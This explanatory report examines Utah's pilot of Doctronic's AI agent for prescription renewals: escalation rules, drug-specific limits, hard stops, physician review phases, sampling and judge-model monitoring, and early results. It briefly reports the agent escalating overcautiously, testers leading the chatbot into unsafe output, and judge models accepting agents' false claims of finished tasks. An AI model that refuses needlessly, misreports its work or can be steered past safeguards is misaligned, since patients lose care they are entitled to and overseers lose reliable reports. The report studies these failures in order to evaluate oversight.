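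The agreement also sets no deadline for the physician's reply and doesn't say what happens to patients who run out of medication while they wait. The company must report how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, the agent's approval rate, and how often its decisions match physicians' decisions, but the agreement sets no targets for these measures. None of them directly counts missed escalations.

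The state's descriptions of the triggers also differ. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) lists cases outside guidelines, complexity and conflicting information, but not complications. The Utah office's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds a sign that a condition is getting worse and a mismatch in the patient's identity or record, and lists all of these as reasons to hand the case to a person. Under the signed agreement, however, patients with a mismatched name go to technical support.

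Other Utah pilots have more concrete triggers. Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic, uses an agent to renew medicines for conditions such as anxiety and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* lists suicidality, severe side effects, signs of mania and pregnancy as reasons for immediate clinician review. Doctronic's formulary includes many of the same kinds of drugs, but its agreement lists none of these conditions. Nolla Health's agent, which treats mild acne, must block or refer anyone under 18, anyone pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone whose acne scores above 3.5 on a standard severity scale. A reviewer can check afterwards whether the agent followed these rules, but this is impossible if a threshold has no published value.

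No list can cover every case that needs a physician, which is a reason to add a general trigger to the specific ones. Patients who know exactly which answers lead to a referral may avoid giving them, but the state could set exact thresholds and keep them confidential.

The company's incentives make the missing numbers more important. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies must treat an escalation as the tool working correctly, and the agreements ensure that a company "gains nothing by escalating less". That is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's finances, since Nonalgorithmic reports that a renewal costs the patient $4 and each referral uses a physician's time. Fewer referrals also raise the approval rate, which is one of the pilot's benchmarks.

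### Rules for particular drugs

After members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns about several drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed more specific rules for them in its May 2026 memorandum.

The strictest proposal was to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and, for the same reason, similar drugs. Flecainide can cause a dangerous heart rhythm, especially in people with a damaged heart. A large trial around 1990 found that it raised the death rate among people who had had a heart attack. Whether it is still safe for a patient depends on the condition of her heart. A physician judges this partly from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A patient can have a new heart problem without noticing it, so better interview questions would not solve this.

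Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel would stay on the list, with questions before every refill. All three prevent clots and therefore make bleeding more likely. The agent would have to ask about:

- unusual bruising, black stools (which can mean bleeding in the stomach), blood in the urine, coughing up blood, or small cuts that keep bleeding
- symptoms that could mean bleeding in the brain
- newly started aspirin or anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which add to the risk of bleeding
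- recent or planned operations and other invasive procedures, because patients often have to stop these drugs beforehand

A single "yes" would send the case to a physician. That makes the rule simple to check, but it will escalate some cases unnecessarily. Iron tablets, which are also on Doctronic's formulary, turn stools dark. Cardiologists often prescribe aspirin with clopidogrel after placing a stent (a small tube that holds an artery open), so a patient who started both last month would answer "yes" even though her treatment is going as planned. A follow-up question could resolve some of these cases, but only if the developers trust the agent to interpret the answer.

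The first supply of these drugs would last 30 days. A physician would see the patient at about day 90 to check her kidneys and whether she still needs the drug, then review her case twice a year. The kidneys remove part of each dose of apixaban and rivaroxaban, so failing kidneys can let the drug build up. She may no longer need the drug, because many people take these medicines only for a limited time, such as a few months after a clot in the leg. For clopidogrel, checking whether she still needs it is probably more useful than checking her kidneys, since the dose doesn't depend on kidney function.

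The office would forbid the agent to renew short courses of corticosteroids, such as prednisone and methylprednisolone, in which the dose falls day by day. One common pack of methylprednisolone starts with six tablets on day one and ends with one on day six. Renewing it puts the patient back on the highest dose, although she may need a diagnosis more than another course. Repeated courses also add up to a large total dose, which clinicians may not notice if she gets them from different clinics.

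Someone who takes prednisone for months would have to see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that. Long-term use can raise blood sugar, thin the bones and suppress the adrenal glands. But stopping suddenly is dangerous, so refusing the drug to a patient who misses the appointment is also risky. The memorandum does not provide for a temporary supply in the meantime, either for these patients or for patients on apixaban who have no recent blood test.

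Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure, makes the kidneys excrete more salt and water. Sodium and potassium in the blood can fall too low, often within weeks, and cause confusion, falls or an irregular heartbeat. The office proposed a basic metabolic panel, a blood test that measures sodium, potassium and kidney function, "on file within 30 days of the first refill", plus a physician's visit at day 90. The wording is unclear about whether the test must come before the refill or can follow it, and only a test done beforehand can stop an unsafe renewal. Hydrochlorothiazide, a related diuretic on the same formulary, can cause the same problems but has no such rule.

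These rules partly address the objection that an agent can't refer a case because of data it doesn't see. An agent that doesn't know whether a patient's potassium is low can still see that there is no result on file and refer her for that reason. This works only for facts that someone has decided in advance to require, so it would not have revealed the psychiatrist's diagnosis of bipolar disorder.

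Flecainide and butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence and is used in some headache tablets, have since been removed from the formulary. The Utah office's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists both removals among the changes to Doctronic's contract, but does not list any of the other drug rules among those changes.

### Emergencies during a routine request

Some cases should go to emergency services rather than to a physician with a queue of renewals. A patient on lisinopril whose tongue is swelling needs an ambulance, and so may someone on rivaroxaban with a sudden severe headache. The Utah office's proposed questions group signs of bleeding in the brain with bruising, and a "yes" to either sends the case to a physician. The agreement requires "immediate physician attention" for urgent cases but sets no time limit and doesn't mention emergency services.

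Utah's telehealth law requires providers to know the medical resources near a patient, including emergency services, so that they can refer the patient to them. The agreement treats the agent as meeting this duty if it follows the escalation protocols. An agent could therefore comply by escalating a suspected brain haemorrhage to a Doctronic physician, and the patient's safety would then depend on how quickly the physician opened the case.

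The agent also has to recognise the emergency, and those caused by medicines can be easy to miss. Glipizide, a diabetes tablet on the formulary, can lower blood sugar dangerously. Propranolol, also on the formulary, can hide two of the usual warning signs, trembling and a racing heart. A patient taking both may report only that she feels sweaty and can't think straight.

The agents that Vatanparvar and colleagues tested had more trouble judging urgency when messages were terse, as they often are from people who want a quick renewal. Direct questions should help, because a patient who doesn't mention that her stools are black may still answer "yes" when the agent asks. Fixed code can then act on her answer, so the model doesn't have to judge how serious it is.

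### The first five months in Utah

In May 2026, Utah published figures for the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the agent recommended a renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or the need for new laboratory tests. Physicians reviewed both groups. They accepted 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the other 9%.

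Fierce Healthcare reports that a second physician then reviewed the cases in that 9% and usually disagreed with the first physician's request. Either the first or the second physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

| Outcome | First physician decides | Either physician's approval is enough |
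|---|---|---|
| Renewal recommended, and appropriate | 655 | 698 |
| Renewal recommended, but a person was needed | 65 | 22 |
| Rightly escalated | 193 | 193 |
| Over-escalated | 87 | 87 |
| Share of cases needing a person that the agent escalated | 75% | 90% |

The last row gives the 193 cases that the agent rightly escalated as a share of all the cases that needed a person, which is 258 by the first standard and 215 by the second. The agent missed 65 of them (about a quarter) or 22 (about a tenth), depending on whose judgement is used. It also escalated about one in nine of the requests that it could have settled itself. Physicians were still checking every recommendation in this period, but if the agent had been working alone, it would have sent the missed renewals to a pharmacy.

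The calculation counts a request for more information as a sign that a person should have decided the case. That is reasonable if the physician could not safely approve the renewal without a laboratory result. But some physicians ask for more than they need, and the second reviewers' disagreement suggests that some did so here.

The 90% figure is probably too high, because second physicians reviewed only the disputed renewals, so they could turn a rejection into an approval but never the reverse. If they had also reviewed the 655 accepted renewals and rejected 3% of them, there would be about 20 more missed cases, and the figure would drop to 82%.

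All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has since begun an independent review. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered, which might not show, for example, that a cardiologist had stopped the drug. Both estimates leave out escalations missed for this reason, so the agent could be catching fewer than 75% of the cases it should escalate.

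The number of correct escalations is also uncertain. Fierce Healthcare applies the 69% to "clinical escalations", and some of the 28% may have gone to a physician for other reasons, such as a patient's request. If a quarter of the 28% did, the agent correctly escalated about 145 cases per 1,000 on clinical grounds, and its share falls to 69% or 87%.

Fierce Healthcare also describes the sample as small, and neither article gives its size. If it was 250 requests, the 3% that neither physician approved would be only seven or eight renewals, so a few different decisions would noticeably change the estimate.

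The disagreements seem to have been mild. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had rated them from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The ratings are the company's own, and a sample this small would probably not include a rare, dangerous mistake.

Doctronic could now adjust the agent to approve more requests, as one of its founders has suggested. If the agent then stopped escalating half of the 87 overcautious cases, about 43 more patients in every 1,000 would get their medicine without waiting for a physician. But if the same change let through one in ten of the 193 cases that the agent had rightly escalated, it would add 19 missed escalations to the 22 or 65. In TechTarget's report, the Utah office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says it isn't rushing to reduce it.

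## Review by clinicians and fixed limits in software

Escalation rules help only with cases that an agent identifies as difficult. If it makes a wrong decision instead of escalating, something else has to catch the mistake. A person can check each decision before it takes effect or a sample afterwards, and fixed software can block certain actions regardless of the language model's output.

| Safeguard | What it can do about a wrong renewal | Main weakness |
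|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Stop it before the pharmacy receives it | The reviewer may approve it out of habit |
| Sampling after release | Reveal the cause, so that developers can fix it | Most wrong renewals fall outside the sample, and the patient may already have taken the medicine |
| Fixed limit in software | Block it every time | It works only if someone wrote a rule for the problem and the data show it |

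### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A physician might approve lisinopril because the agent's summary lists no reason against it, and might not ask whether the patient is pregnant because the summary doesn't mention pregnancy.

Reviewers may find it harder to stay alert when the agent is usually right. If 97 of every 100 recommendations are sound, a physician who approves all of them unread is right 97% of the time and may never learn that the other three were wrong. Her agreement is therefore poor evidence that the agent is safe. The American College of Physicians raised both points in a June 2026 letter to Utah's medical licensing board, warning of automation bias and arguing that agreement rates alone do not establish that a system is safe to work independently.

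A company can measure how many problems its reviewers miss by planting test cases. If it adds 40 invented requests, each with a known problem, to the physicians' queue and the physicians catch 30, they are missing about a quarter of the bad renewals. The true number of bad renewals is then about a third higher than the number they find. The company could also have some physicians decide before they see the agent's recommendation. Utah's agreement with Doctronic does not require either of these checks.

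### An experiment on when to show the advice

Research on when to show clinicians an AI's advice has had mixed results. In one study, physicians diagnosed more accurately when they saw the advice after making their own judgement. In another, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw it first, and rarely changed their minds when it came later.

Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition Technology*, tested timing on 50 licensed US pharmacists. The software recognised pills in photographs and was not a language model. On each trial, a pharmacist compared a picture of the prescribed medicine with a picture of the pills in the bottle, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each pharmacist did 100 trials in each of three conditions, in varying order:

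- no assistance
- the software's verdict on screen from the start
- a message only when the software disagreed with the pharmacist's decision, asking the pharmacist to confirm or change it

The software is normally 98.5% accurate, but the researchers included a larger share of the images it got wrong, which lowered its accuracy in the experiment to about 79%. In a typical set of 100 bottles, 76 were correct and 24 were wrong. The software rejected 16 of the correct bottles and missed five of the wrong ones. After each assisted trial, the pharmacists learned whether they and the software had been right, and rated their trust in the software from 0 to 100.

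Pharmacists' trust in the software changed by an average of 15.8 points when it interrupted them, 6.1 when its verdict was on screen from the start, and 2.8 when it agreed with the pharmacist and did not interrupt. When it interrupted to wrongly flag a bottle that the pharmacist had correctly accepted, trust fell by 18.1 points. The same mistake lowered trust by 16.0 points when the verdict was visible from the start. A correct verdict typically raised trust by about two points, so one false alarm cancelled the gain from about eight correct verdicts.

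By the published counts, 837 of the software's 1,031 interruptions (81%) were mistaken, because the pharmacist had been right. Some of the table's other counts don't fit the study's design. For example, the table lists 76 false alarms and 800 missed wrong bottles, but the mix of trials implies about 800 false alarms and 250 missed wrong bottles. Some labels or counts are probably misplaced, but that wouldn't affect the 81%, which depends only on whether the pharmacist or the software was right.

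Even at its normal accuracy, the software would raise many false alarms. If 100 bottles in 10,000 were wrong, and the software was 98.5% accurate on both correct and wrong bottles, it would flag about 98 of the wrong ones and 149 of the correct ones. About 60% of its flags would be false alarms, because correct bottles are so much more common.

The experiment measured trust, and its published analysis doesn't show whether pharmacists caught more wrong bottles with either design. The software was also wrong about one time in five. Reviewers of a more reliable agent would see few mistakes and might come to trust it enough to stop checking. Kim and colleagues note that trust may develop differently when errors are rare, and leave that question to future research.

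### Utah's three phases

Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy starts with review before release and gradually relaxes it:

1. **Phase One.** Physicians review every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives anything.
2. **Phase Two.** Physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards.
3. **Phase Three.** Physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

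In the first two phases, the physicians judge whether each decision was appropriate, whether the agent took an accurate medication history, how well it screened for interactions, and how well it reasoned.

News reports describe stricter review at the start of Utah's pilot. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that physicians must review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) gives the same number, citing Politico. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*, describes review of 250 renewals per medication category, followed by a random sample of 10%.

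The signed agreement takes precedence over these accounts. It specifies 250 patients in total, and Stanford Law School describes it the same way. The state can amend the plan in writing, but its later descriptions of the phases don't mention drug classes. Doctronic may have chosen to review more than the agreement requires, in which case it could stop the extra reviews.

Accounts of Phase Two also differ. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases, while the agreement requires review of all of them. In April 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce told the medical licensing board that clinicians would review these prescriptions "soon after" they were issued. The department also wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before moving on from Phase One, though the agreement sets no pass marks.

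The review serves a different purpose in Phase Two than in Phase One. According to Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, a prescription is almost always waiting at the pharmacy within 30 minutes of the start of the conversation, so a physician who reviews the case the next morning may find that the patient has already taken a dose. This is a serious problem if the agent has renewed a drug that interacts dangerously with another one she takes. A levothyroxine dose that is slightly too high is a minor problem, because the harm builds up slowly and the physician can call her.

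The pilot was still in Phase One about seven months after it began.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals and find none that would have caused harm. If the true rate of harmful renewals is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^250, which is about 5% when *p* is 1.2%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore rules out rates above about 1.2%, but not lower ones.

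A quick way to estimate this limit is to divide three by the number of cases, which gives 0.24% for 1,250 cases. The table applies the same reasoning to the different accounts of the pilot and to a service that issues 10,000 renewals a month.

| Renewals reviewed, none harmful | How this number could arise | Highest rate not ruled out | Harmful renewals a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 250 requests, of which the agent recommends 72% for renewal | 1.65% | 165 |
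| 250 | Phase One, with one renewal per patient | 1.2% | 120 |
| 350 | Phase One, then 10% of the next 1,000 | 0.85% | 85 |
| 1,250 | Phases One and Two under the agreement | 0.24% | 24 |
| 2,250 | 250 in each of the formulary's nine or so broad classes | 0.13% | 13 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. But a regulator who wants evidence that fewer than one renewal in 1,000 is harmful needs about 3,000 reviews that find no harm, more than twice as many as the first two phases provide. If the physicians find a single harmful renewal among the first 250, the limit rises from 1.2% to 1.9%.

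Counting by drug class would also reveal problems that a single total can hide. If ten of the first 250 patients take a blood thinner and all ten renewals are fine, the true rate of harmful renewals for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. The other 240 patients, who take drugs for allergies or cholesterol, provide almost no evidence about that rate.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every harmful renewal. If they catch only half, the limit for 250 clean reviews doubles to 2.4%. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but Pavelle says many patients return for a second or third prescription. An undisclosed kidney problem could make all of one patient's renewals unsuitable.

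Finally, it assumes that the agent stays the same. Doctronic plans to keep improving the agent, using clinical outcomes in its training. If the company changes the model or makes it less cautious after Phase One, the 250 reviews will be evidence about an earlier version. A regulator could require the company to repeat some of the review after each major change, but the agreement doesn't require this.

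### Sampling after release

In Phase Three, most renewals reach patients without a physician looking at them. If the agent issues 10,000 renewals in a month and ten are wrong, a random 5% sample of 500 renewals has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones, because the chance of missing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With a 10% sample, the chance of including at least one is about 65%.

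To have a 95% chance, physicians would have to review about 26% of renewals, or 2,600 a month. This also assumes that they recognise any wrong renewal they review.

The agent's repeated errors are easier to find over time. If it makes the same ten errors every month, a 5% sample will almost certainly catch at least one within a year, and will catch the first after about two and a half months on average. By then, about 25 patients will have received a wrong renewal. Sampling can therefore help find a recurring flaw, but it offers little protection to any one patient. Doctronic has agreed to log every decision point, which should help it trace the other patients.

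Physicians could find more errors with the same effort by reviewing a larger share of the riskier cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 renewals contain ten errors, and that six of these are among the 1,000 renewals for patients on many medicines or on high-risk drugs such as apixaban. If physicians review 250 of those 1,000 and 250 of the other 9,000, they have about an 84% chance of seeing at least one error, compared with 40% if they choose 500 at random from all 10,000. They should still choose at random within each group, because otherwise they can't estimate the overall error rate.

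The agreement doesn't specify how to choose the 5% to 10%. The state's letter describes random sampling, which is a fair way to estimate the error rate but inefficient for finding rare mistakes.

### Hard stops

A hard stop is a fixed software rule that blocks an action even if the patient has persuaded the language model to take it or the model has made a mistake in its reasoning. To renew a prescription, the model would fill in a request with the drug, strength and number of days. A separate program would then check the request against its rules and either send it to the pharmacy or refuse it.

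This works only if the model has no other way to reach the pharmacy. An agent that can also operate a web browser or make phone calls might accidentally bypass the rule. The program should also identify drugs by product code instead of name, so that a rule about lisinopril also covers Zestril.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports that Doctronic has hard stops against unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. Similar rules could enforce the formulary and the limit of 30, 60 or 90 days, and block certain drug combinations. Doctronic's formulary includes both sildenafil, for erectile dysfunction, and nitroglycerin, for chest pain, and taking them together can make blood pressure fall dangerously. A program can refuse to renew either drug if the fill record shows the other, but this check would miss sildenafil that the patient bought without leaving a record.

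Some of the extra rules that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed in May 2026 would make good hard stops. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the office wanted "current laboratory values" on file before release. A programmer would still have to decide how old a current value can be. The rule would also need to check the result, because a program that only looks for a recent test would release the drug to a patient whose test shows failing kidneys.

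The proposed ban on renewing short courses of steroids is harder to write as code. A program can recognise methylprednisolone's six-day pack by its product code, but prednisone tablets have the same code whether the patient takes them for a week or for years. The software could renew prednisone only when the fill record shows several consecutive monthly supplies, and send every other prednisone request to a physician.

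Hard stops, like language models, can fail when data is missing, so a safe rule also stops when it finds a blank, such as an allergy list that failed to load.

Fixed rules also stop some renewals that should go ahead, just as some rule-based warnings in the NHS study were unnecessary. A hard stop should therefore prevent the agent from acting alone but let a physician approve the renewal, since a patient who needs the drug may otherwise go without it.

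### Interaction databases

An interaction database lists pairs of drugs that can cause problems when taken together, usually with a grade for severity. Doctronic uses one from First Databank. Ten medicines form 45 possible pairs, so the software may find several interactions in a patient whose treatment is going well.

The developers must decide which grades of interaction block a renewal, which send it to a physician, and which the agent can settle by asking the patient a question. Lisinopril with sacubitril-valsartan warrants a block, while lisinopril with spironolactone warrants a referral or a check of the latest potassium result. Medical Economics reports that Doctronic's agent must refer a case whenever it detects a potential interaction. This is cautious, but if it applies to every listed pair, physicians will get referrals for many patients who take a common combination safely.

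Databases and hard stops don't control the rest of the conversation, so an agent that can't renew a drug can still give a patient bad advice about taking it. Outside testers found that people who set out to misuse Doctronic's chatbot could lead it into unsafe output. The state replied that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users and that the hard stops cover controlled substances. That reply is reasonable for the riskiest drugs, but most of the harm described in earlier sections involves ordinary medicines and patients who are trying to be honest.

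### A second model as judge

Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every patient conversation, a method known as "LLM as a judge". The model would flag anything that looks unsafe, either during the conversation or afterward. Unlike a physician, it can review all 10,000 conversations a month.

If the judge catches 70% of wrong renewals and wrongly flags 3% of sound ones, physicians checking its flags on 10,000 renewals with ten errors would review about 307 cases and find seven errors. A random sample of 500 renewals would contain an average of 0.5 errors.

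The main objection is that similar models may make the same mistakes. If all ten errors come from one misread phrase, a judge that misreads it the same way will miss all ten. Using a model from another company may help, but Mo and colleagues' test with invented drug names showed that different models can still make the same mistake.

A judge also can't catch an error that depends on a fact missing from everything it reads, such as a cardiologist's decision to stop a drug. Suppose the agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 renewals, and the judge and a reviewing physician each miss 10% of the errors they have the information to catch. If they have that information for all 100 errors and their misses are independent, about one error gets through. But if 20 of the errors depend on facts that neither can see, about 21 get through. A third or fourth reviewer with the same information would hardly change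 that number.

Judge models have tended to accept an agent's false claim to have completed a task, so a judge should have access to the log of the agent's actions and, where possible, the patient's health record. Testing the judge with planted errors would show how many it misses. The agreement omits the judge model's name, its error rate and who handles the cases it flags.

### What professional bodies have asked for

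Most of the professional bodies that have commented on the pilot want physicians to keep approving renewals before release. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) took the strictest position, calling for the pilot's immediate suspension in its April letter. It argued that each refill requires a clinical reassessment to adjust doses, check for side effects and new interactions, and confirm that the medicine still works. Many ordinary renewals don't meet that standard either, so the board's argument is stronger as a description of good care than as a comparison between the agent and current practice.

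The American Medical Association objects that even a small error rate can cause real harm when a system handles many patients, as its chief executive, John Whyte, told Nolan. The association has also warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

ACP urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until there is clear, independently validated evidence of safety and effectiveness, but it did not ask for the pilot to end. It wants tests in varied, real-world settings with representative patients, and published measures of performance. The tests should look for clinically significant problems the system missed, as well as measure how often it agrees with a physician. ACP also asked for continued monitoring and a way to report adverse events and near misses.

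Members of Utah's pharmacy board raised concerns about particular drugs, and these concerns helped prompt the proposed rules on blood tests and short steroid courses.

The state let the pilot continue because a physician was reviewing every decision. That reason will no longer apply once Doctronic enters Phase Two, so the state will need other evidence that the agent can safely act before a physician reviews its decisions.

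Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah brought in outside evaluators when it launched further pilots in October. Their review would be most informative if they could read patients' health records and made their own decisions before seeing the agent's.

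## Results of the first deployments

Doctronic's agent had been renewing prescriptions in Utah for about ten months when the state brought in outside evaluators in October 2026. By then, a pharmacy chain in Vermont had introduced and withdrawn an AI phone assistant.

### Launch and the medical board's letter

The 12-month agreement took effect in October 2025, but Doctronic did not renew its first prescriptions until December, a state spokesperson told The Salt Lake Tribune (2026). The state announced the pilot on 6 January. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the country's first state-approved programme in which an AI system can legally take part in medical decisions about renewals.

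Doctronic reports that clinicians agreed with its treatment plans 99.2% of the time in a study of 500 patient encounters. The study tested treatment plans, so it doesn't measure how well the agent notices that an old prescription no longer suits a patient.

Nobody had consulted the Utah Medical Licensing Board about the pilot. Its members learned of it from the news, its chair told Perrone. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment and warned that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal before launch, and accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety. It also offered to help find safe ways to use AI in medicine.

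The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested many changes, and that it had adopted a good number of them. It denied any financial interest in the outcome and said it could change or cancel the pilot at any time. In a footnote, it questioned whether board members could properly issue such a letter outside a public meeting. It also invited the board to review the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

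The reply answered the immediate safety concern, since a physician was approving every renewal. It did less to answer the complaint about consultation. Physicians had advised the state, but Perrone reports that the five members of the body overseeing the pilot are AI specialists and that none are doctors. The board has since set up a working group on AI, which meets regularly with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to discuss proposals.

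According to the minutes of a later Utah Medical Licensing Board meeting, the board's chair, Alan Smith, said that an AI's interpretation can only be as good as the information it receives, and that patients sometimes leave out part of their history.

### What the state counted in the first months

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received two monthly reports from Doctronic. The office and the company had agreed to start with core safety measures and leave economic and health outcomes for later. Neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents to the office.

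A count of harms from an agent's prescription renewals depends on someone connecting each harm to the renewal. A patient whose potassium rises dangerously on spironolactone will probably go to an emergency department, where clinicians may not know that an agent renewed the drug and may have no reason to tell the state.

The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes, for example about patients who valued help in other languages or at any hour, and about pharmacists who found the service convenient when a prescription had run out.

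*Healthcare AI*, slides that the State of Utah prepared for the medical board, makes the stronger claim that physicians agreed with the agent's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, because careful physicians often differ on borderline cases. But equal rates can hide different kinds of disagreement. Suppose two physicians disagree on nine renewals in 100, all of them borderline. An agent could also disagree with each physician on nine, including two where its decision is dangerous. Looking separately at the cases where the physicians agree with each other but reject the agent's decision can help find such errors.

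### The data to September

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the figures that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the public radio station KUER published them on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and its agent completed fewer than 600. Among the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns, and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the agent in those cases.

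More than 1,700 requests, or about three in four, therefore ended in some other way. Nonalgorithmic does not break these down by outcome. Presumably some patients failed the identity or label check, asked for a drug outside the formulary or gave up partway, and the agent referred others to a physician.

In the five-month results, the agent recommended a renewal in 72% of cases. If that share held, and if "completed" means that the agent recommended a renewal, 600 completed requests would come from about 830 cases. The remaining 1,500 or so requests, nearly two-thirds of the total, would have ended before the agent made any clinical decision. This estimate is uncertain because a physician had to approve every renewal in Phase One, so it is unclear what the agent "completed" by itself.

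The unfinished requests matter for safety because most of the people who made them presumably needed their medicine. If the software turned away someone who qualified for a renewal, it made an error of omission. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but its count would miss such patients if it covers only the renewals that were issued.

Thirteen rejected renewals out of 600 would be about 2.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 4%. Doctronic's own figure of 97% agreement with physicians is compatible with that range. If the 13 renewals were the 3% on which physicians disagreed, physicians would have reviewed about 430.

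As long as physicians were checking renewals before release, they should have stopped these 13 before they reached a pharmacy, which would make them near misses. But if the agent approved and rejected renewals in the same way in Phase Two, when medicine goes out before physicians review the renewal, two physicians would reject about 22 of every 1,000 renewals over safety. Doctronic rated the early disagreements as mild, but nobody has published ratings for these 13.

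The lack of adverse events is limited evidence of the agent's own safety because it resulted from the work of the agent and the physicians together. Even if the agent had worked alone, 600 renewals without harm would rule out only harm rates above about 0.5%.

All of these numbers came from the company. The Utah office's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the office verifies key figures, starting with safety, and that the law requires it to audit participants. Nonalgorithmic reported in November that the state was only then reviewing Doctronic's results, and was relying on ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. At six minutes a case, the ten clinicians could check 600 renewals in about six hours each. They could also examine a sample of the requests that did not end in a renewal, which might show how many people went without medicine they should have had.

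### Why the pilot may stay in Phase One

In July, Perrone reported that Doctronic expected to move soon to fully automated refills, but the state had already made that harder. The signed agreement required physicians to review the renewals for 250 patients in total. According to the Utah office's FAQ page, each group of medicines now advances separately, once 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled and the office approves the move. This explains why some news reports described a count for each drug class. Deseret News (2026), for example, reported in April that the system needed 250 in each of nine classes and had not yet met that requirement.

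The new rule is an improvement, since a good record with allergy tablets no longer counts as evidence about blood thinners, but it also slows the pilot considerably. With fewer than 600 completed renewals by September, at most two groups could have reached 250. All nine groups need 2,250 renewals in total, which would take almost three years at that pace, even if the renewals were spread evenly across the groups. Utah law allows a pilot to run for 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions. The groups would get there sooner if the state also counts prescriptions that physicians approved after a referral, or if the service becomes more popular.

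Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. The Utah office states on its FAQ page that it has to decide on any continuation. On 19 November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available, but neither source reports a formal extension or a move to Phase Two.

### The case for continuing and the case for stopping

Doctronic can argue that waiting weeks for an appointment is itself dangerous. According to the Utah office's policy memorandum, new patients in the state may wait several weeks or months for an appointment, while the agent can handle an eligible request in minutes. The faster service would help rural patients and people between doctors most. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who sits on the state's advisory group, considers most of the drugs low risk.

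There is no figure for how many of the 600 patients would otherwise have gone without. If most of them could have called their own clinic, the benefit is convenience. According to the memorandum, the people who choose the service may also differ from other patients in ways nobody has measured.

The state's best argument for the pilot is that it revealed the 13 bad renewals. In an ordinary clinic, a second physician rarely checks a clinician's renewal decisions, so nobody knows how many are unsafe. The pilot is small and records each decision while a physician can still stop a mistake. The state has also responded to criticism by removing flecainide and butalbital from the pilot and tightening the rule for leaving Phase One.

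Critics can reply that physicians found the 13 cases by checking the agent's work, a step the pilot is designed to phase out. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing but thinks it should meet rigorous standards like those for doctors, who train and pass tests for years before they treat patients alone. He calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026).

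Worst Pills, Best Pills, a publication of the consumer group Public Citizen, argues that state medical boards, rather than commerce departments, should decide when and how AI takes part in care. Utah responds that its legislature created the office to run temporary tests like this one, and that the agency regulating the profession has to sign each agreement. That agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which the medical board only advises.

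The state's argument is stronger for Phase One, because a physician who reviews every renewal along with the agent's interview probably gives it at least as much attention as a physician working through a queue. The critics have a better case about the later phases, since the only figures so far come from an agent whose work was backed by a physician.

### Pilots that Utah approved later

Utah has approved more agents while it studies the first. In its slides, the state asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals. The approved pilots differ in what the agent can decide, so their likely errors differ too.

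| Pilot | What the agent may do | Error to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common medicines | Renewing a drug that another clinician has stopped |
| Legion Health | Renew certain psychiatric medicines | Missing mania or suicidal thoughts that the patient does not mention |
| August AI | Refill medicines that a physician has already prescribed | Much the same as Doctronic, depending on the formulary |
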